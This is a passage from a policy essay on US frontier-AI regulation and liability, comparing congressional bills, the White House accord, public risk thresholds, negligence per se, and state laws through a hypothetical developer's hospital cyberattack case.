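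The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry. It could recommend changes but not make them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late unless decisions are recorded as they are made and verification is truly independent. The bill would require developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years. But it doesn't specify which records Larkfield has to create while building a model, so an IVO might have to reconstruct a decision from whatever the company wrote down.

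### The Senate's duty of care

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Senate negotiators have discussed a different approach that would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026), the government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge its decisions in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

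A duty to take reasonable steps could require more than the House bill's test. Larkfield could pass the House test if its model were very useful, but under the duty it would still have to explain why leaving out a $1 million filter was reasonable. The duty would also apply directly to Larkfield, so breaking it would presumably be an offense.

The Senate proposal could restrict lawsuits more than the House clause, which covers only certain kinds of rules, such as rules on disclosure. Rozen reported that the Senate proposal would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. If it covered every state law on those risks, it might also block negligence claims over them. If only the government could enforce the federal duty, the victims of a biological attack might then have no claim against the developer. The effect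 would depend on the exact wording, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that nobody had published a text.

The negotiators also disagreed about who should test the models. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it, and Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democratic negotiator, wanted developers to work with government experts. Government testers would not depend on a developer for their income, but they would face the same shortage of expertise that hampered the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

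The talks had stalled by 29 September. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, said there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could take up a bill only in the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cantwell later released her own framework for catastrophic risks. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Congress therefore has some proposals that would reduce developers' liability and others that would increase it.

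### Internal standards under the White House accord

While Congress argues, the six companies that signed the White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are due to adopt their own safety standards by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these "minimum internal standards" are for controls that monitor the companies' models' alignment and prevent unexpected access to computer systems. The companies are supposed to announce by 31 December 2026 how they will introduce the controls. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January to review its compliance.

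The companies will write these standards, and none of the dated commitments requires the government to approve them. Unlike IVOs, the auditors that the companies have agreed to hire don't need a license, and Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also gives the companies no immunity. If Larkfield had signed and then ignored its own minimum standards, the family could use that as evidence of carelessness. If Larkfield had followed them, it could point out that it did what the rest of the industry was doing. Courts generally treat following industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof, because a whole industry can be careless.

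## Public risk limits as a way to hold developers to account

Under the White House accord, six companies will measure themselves against safety standards that they wrote. Supporters of public limits want a government to decide how much risk is too much, so that developers have to meet a standard somebody else chose. Public limits don't require a liability shield, and several recent proposals combine official standards with full liability.

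### What a public number would change

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early version of the argument in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. They suggested stating directly how much risk is unacceptable, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They thought regulators were ultimately better placed than companies to define such limits.

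Suppose an agency decides that no developer's models may create more than a 1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Larkfield would no longer decide for itself how much of this risk to accept. Its managers would have weighed the company's profits against harm that falls mostly on other people, whereas an agency is at least supposed to consider both.

Hospitals, insurers and rival developers could argue about a government's risk limit before it took effect. A US agency that writes a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, consider comments and explain its decision, while Larkfield's managers can pick a threshold in a private meeting. Consultation can substantially change a proposal. The first draft of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covered malicious use. After a roundtable and a workshop, the final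 version added risks such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption.

A common limit would also make developers easier to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes two models from April 2026 that took the same test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as high-risk under its own framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks and so left any safeguards voluntary. Under a common limit, both companies would have had to act, and outsiders could have checked whether they did.

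A developer also couldn't loosen a public limit by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that many models already gave the kind of help described in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, if the threshold was read literally. The company thought this reading missed the risks it was worried about and said it would probably change the wording, as Anterola and colleagues report. It revised the threshold in May. The same company wrote the test, judged its own models against it and then decided the test was wrong, although it was open about this and the new wording may well be better.

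The limit would constrain the government too. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases using criteria it has not specified. Developers can't plan around an unpublished limit, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it equally to every company.

### When breaking a limit proves negligence

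If Larkfield exceeded a public limit, it would have broken a rule, which can make a lawsuit against it much easier to win. Normally a jury decides what reasonable care required, but under a doctrine called negligence per se, the court uses the standard set by a safety law. A defendant who breaks such a law without a valid excuse is negligent if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like the plaintiff. For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian can't argue that a careful driver might have done the same.

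Many states follow this doctrine. Others treat the violation as creating a rebuttable presumption of negligence, or only as evidence of it. Some also distinguish statutes from agency rules. In New York, violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty can be negligence per se, but violating an agency's regulation is usually only some evidence of negligence. A legislature could therefore give a risk limit more force in court by writing it into the statute. A tolerance that an agency approved only for Larkfield might carry less weight, because a court could see it as a decision about one company rather than a general safety law.

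Under negligence per se, the family in the hospital case would have to show that Larkfield's risk was really above 1%, rather than that the filter was worth its cost. A single attack doesn't prove the risk was that high, and their best evidence would again be the company's own estimates.

They would also have to prove that the violation caused the patient's death. Suppose Larkfield's true risk was 1.5%. If the company had obeyed the law, the chance of an attack could still have been 1%, so the violation accounts for only a third of the risk. If R is the actual risk and L is the limit, the share of the risk due to the violation is

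(R − L) / R

A plaintiff normally has to show that the violation more likely than not caused the harm. The family could show that from the figures alone only if Larkfield's risk was more than twice the limit. They would do better to prove that a particular missing safeguard would have stopped this attack. A rule that requires specific safeguards is therefore more useful to victims than a limit on probability.

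### A limit on the speed of AI research

The most fully developed number that Anterola and colleagues propose concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Such models could make new dangers appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is double the normal rate over a year, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If "several months" means three, the two thresholds require the same amount of extra progress:

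(5 − 1) × ¼ year = (2 − 1) × 1 year

Both come to one additional year of normal progress. The proposed common limit is five times a developer's earlier rate of progress, sustained for at least three months.

The researchers measure progress with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. They tested the limit on Claude Mythos Preview, using approximate scores from Anthropic's report on the model. They based the earlier trend on the 357 days between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points. It rose by another 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Progress was therefore 2.66 times as fast as the trend (357/134). The model did not cross the limit, which would have required a gain of about 30 points in those 134 days.

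The limit is clear and easy to check, but loose. A developer could progress at 2.66 times the trend indefinitely without crossing it. After a year at that speed, it would have made 1.66 years of extra progress, well over the one year that the two companies' thresholds imply. Anthropic's own threshold would apply by then if automation was a plausible cause, but the common limit would not. The looseness does no harm if the limit is only a minimum requirement and Anthropic keeps its stricter rule. But if the law treated meeting the limit as sufficient, Anthropic would have an official reason to relax that rule.

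A developer close to the limit could also stay under it by delaying a release, because the calculation divides the gain by the time between models. Meanwhile, it could use the new model internally, where automated research would happen. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside audits may be necessary for this reason.

### Can anyone enforce an uncertain number?

An obvious objection to public limits is that estimates of catastrophic risk are too uncertain for the limits to be enforced. The same researchers' work on cyberattacks illustrates the problem. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, they calculate that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. To keep the increase below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

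But the $500 billion figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the target anywhere from about 7% to 0.7%. Many of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the ways AI helps defenders. If better defenses offset three-quarters of the harm from the least skilled attackers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Unrestricted access still looks too dangerous in all these cases, but the calculation can't show whether releasing the model only to vetted customers would be safe enough.

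They decline to give a number for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate against what happened.

If Larkfield's risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, an agency could hardly fine the company for being at 1.2%. Raman and colleagues reply that regulators should aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a safety margin for the uncertainty. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended a more practical approach, using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds and then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating the chance of a disaster.

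Roughly, the proposed cyber rule would require a developer to add stronger safeguards once its model could complete the simulated network attack at all, using a fixed amount of computation. Anterola and colleagues say the rule would stand even if their dollar estimates were wrong. But test results are also uncertain. Two successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Models also succeed more often with more computation, so a model that didn't complete the attack in the official test could still do so for criminals willing to spend more.

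Enforcing tests instead of probabilities answers the objection well, but it gives up part of the original idea. The public number would guide the choice of tests, much as the nuclear safety goals guide regulation, but exceeding it would not by itself break the law. Uncertainty also isn't much of an argument for leaving the choice to Larkfield, since the company would rely on the same weak estimates to pick 1% for itself.

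### Who writes the number

A more serious objection concerns who would shape the limit. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which focuses on military AI, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. They say talk of an arms race with China has helped technologists replace established safety engineering with weaker and vaguer standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry.

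Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who argued that utilities had their own reasons to want safe reactors. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure risks and elected institutions should decide which ones were acceptable. Khlaaf and West object that developers promise in their safety frameworks to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or giving a number. Engineers grade a conventional safety system by how often it fails when needed, and even the lowest grade requires it to fail no more than 10% of the time. Larkfield's filter, which cuts the risk from 0.8% to 0.3%, would exceed that limit because it would fail to stop about 38% of attacks.

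Some of their argument is less convincing now, because they called many claims about dangerous AI capabilities speculative a year before Mythos Preview completed most of its simulated network attacks. But their point about who should decide doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

A French AI safety center coordinated the work on the proposed limit on AI research, and the researchers looked for a limit that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all implicitly accepted. This makes the limit easier for the companies to adopt, but also means it can't be much stricter than the least demanding of their own thresholds.

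In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) raises a similar concern about OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, which she reviewed for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She writes that a government that merely ratified companies' proposals would not meet the spirit of a democratic process. She also warns that capture could happen through the measurements. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to develop methods for measuring how far AI is speeding up its own improvement, using help and data from developers. Whoever defines the measurement largely decides what counts as dangerous, even if Congress writes a neutral law.

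No agency could set a sensible limit without drawing on what developers know. Khan accepts this and recommends published methods, independent validation, and leaving the final text to the public body. These objections count against ratification more than against public limits in general, because an agency can listen to Larkfield and study its tests without using its proposal as the first draft.

### The promises that California and New York enforce

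Developers already face some legal accountability without ratification. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Both states cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, but New York raises the cap to $3 million for later violations.

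These laws make it harder for a company to ignore a promise it has published, but Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 doesn't penalize a company for failing to meet a shared minimum standard.

Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, as they do under SB 3444. Suppose Larkfield's lawyers are choosing between "we will install any filter that prevents more harm than it costs" and "we will consider appropriate safeguards". If Larkfield made the first promise and then left out the $1 million filter, it could owe a fine of up to $1 million, and the family could show the jury the broken promise. The second wording would mostly avoid both problems because it is harder to break.

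The fine gives a developer little reason to weaken its framework, because it is tiny for a company of this size. The effect on lawsuits is probably a stronger reason. Other pressures discourage weakening the framework, since customers and employees may notice if it is vague, and a company that has signed the EU's code has to defend its criteria to the AI Office.

There is little evidence so far on which effect is larger. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, and dropped cyberattacks as a category. This fits the prediction only loosely, because the previous version set no threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic said it rewrote the policy out of concern about less careful rivals. A better test would compare every large developer's framework before and after the law took effect and count how many firm commitments became vaguer.

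A public minimum would reduce the problem, because a developer could not promise less than the minimum. It could still avoid promising more.

### Official standards with full liability

The Future of Life Institute has drafted two model bills for state legislatures that would increase developers' liability. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would declare that a frontier model is a product, which is currently disputed. Courts would judge whether a model was defective partly by looking at its safeguards, testing and human controls. Complying with a regulation or industry standard would "not by itself defeat liability". Developers would have to keep safety records for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

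The second bill is tougher. As described in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models caused, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. A catastrophe would mean at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. This is almost the reverse of Illinois's SB 3444, which would have protected careless developers once the damage reached a similar size. If the worm's attack on the hospital group counted as a significant disruption, the family would have to prove that Larkfield's model caused it, but the filter and the 1% limit would no longer matter. A company too poor to pay for the disaster would still be judgment-proof.

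The definition may also cover more than the drafters intended. It adds up harm over any 12-month period, and most of the extra $67.9 billion a year in the cyber calculation above comes from small crimes such as phishing. If courts counted those losses as property damage caused by the model, a developer could become strictly liable for ordinary online fraud.

ARI would have a federal regulator write minimum standards and require each developer's framework to meet them. The regulator would consider companies' practices and outside research but make its own judgment, and later standards could not allow more risk to the public than earlier ones. Government examiners would check whether a developer followed its framework, a task private verifiers might eventually help with. The examiners alone would judge whether the framework was good enough. No examination result would give a developer immunity,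 a safe harbor or a presumption in its favor.

ARI's plan would let states set stricter standards than the federal ones. A developer that met a federal rule would automatically satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. This would remove much of the duplicate paperwork that developers complain about, though developers and states would presumably argue over which rule was more protective.

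OpenAI's blueprint is less clear about liability. It opposes "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms, which leaves room for narrower ones. Khan notes that the blueprint doesn't specify what standard of care developers would owe, who could sue, or whether compliance would be a complete defense or only evidence of care. The blueprint would also override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". Khan warns that Congress could remove those laws years before the federal tests meant to replace them exist.

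Under the blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the agency would have less influence when it was too busy to finish on time. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

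| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Effect of compliance in a lawsuit | Stricter state law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product liability bill | Courts, using a list of factors | Not a defense by itself | Other state claims and powers continue |
| Strict liability bill | No standard of care for catastrophes | No effect, since care is irrelevant | Other state claims and powers continue |
| ARI's plan | Federal regulator | No immunity, safe harbor or presumption | Allowed |
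| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress and CAISI, with developers' help | Unclear, but no blanket safe harbor | Overridden for the same risks |

Congress has not settled on any of these designs. The House draft on lawsuits that Law360 reported would fit well with a public minimum. The Senate draft that Stan described could override the strict liability bill in any state that had passed it, because that bill singles out AI developers and might not qualify as general tort law.

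### What it costs to keep approval from becoming a shield

Several clauses in these proposals could be added to a ratification law to protect the ability to sue and keep the limit from becoming a ceiling, but each has a drawback.

| Clause | What it prevents | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance gives no immunity, safe harbor or presumption | A developer using approval to end a lawsuit | A jury can penalize a developer for skipping a precaution that the agency thought wasteful |
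| States may set stricter limits | One agency's mistake binding the whole country | Developers may face different limits in different states |
| The agency writes the limit | A developer's proposal becoming the law | The agency needs more experts and more time |
| Later limits may not allow more risk | Lobbying to weaken the limit | An unnecessarily strict limit is hard to correct |
| Approval ends when the model changes or the developer withheld evidence | Old approvals covering new dangers | Frequent reviews, which may delay safety improvements too |
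| Missing records count against the developer | Approval based on evidence that nobody can check later | Years of sensitive logs that hackers could steal |
| The law expires after a fixed period | A captured system becoming permanent | Useful protections may lapse if Congress can't agree |

The first clause protects victims the most, but it is also the most clearly unfair to developers. Even if the agency had studied Larkfield's filter and found that it wasn't worth its true cost, a jury could still decide that leaving it out was careless. Larkfield could show the jury the agency's analysis, which would often be persuasive, but it could still lose.

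ARI expects the regulator to learn from developers that demonstrate stronger safeguards, so developers would have an incentive to hide improvements that might bring a stricter limit. The rule against allowing more risk would strengthen that incentive. Government examiners would make such improvements harder to hide, at least once Larkfield had tested them.

Removing the liability shield also makes a voluntary scheme, such as Dean Ball's proposal or California's SB 813, much less attractive to developers. Larkfield would have little reason to submit its risk tolerance to an agency that might reject it. A legislature that wants public limits without a shield will therefore probably have to make them compulsory or offer another reward, such as access to government contracts.
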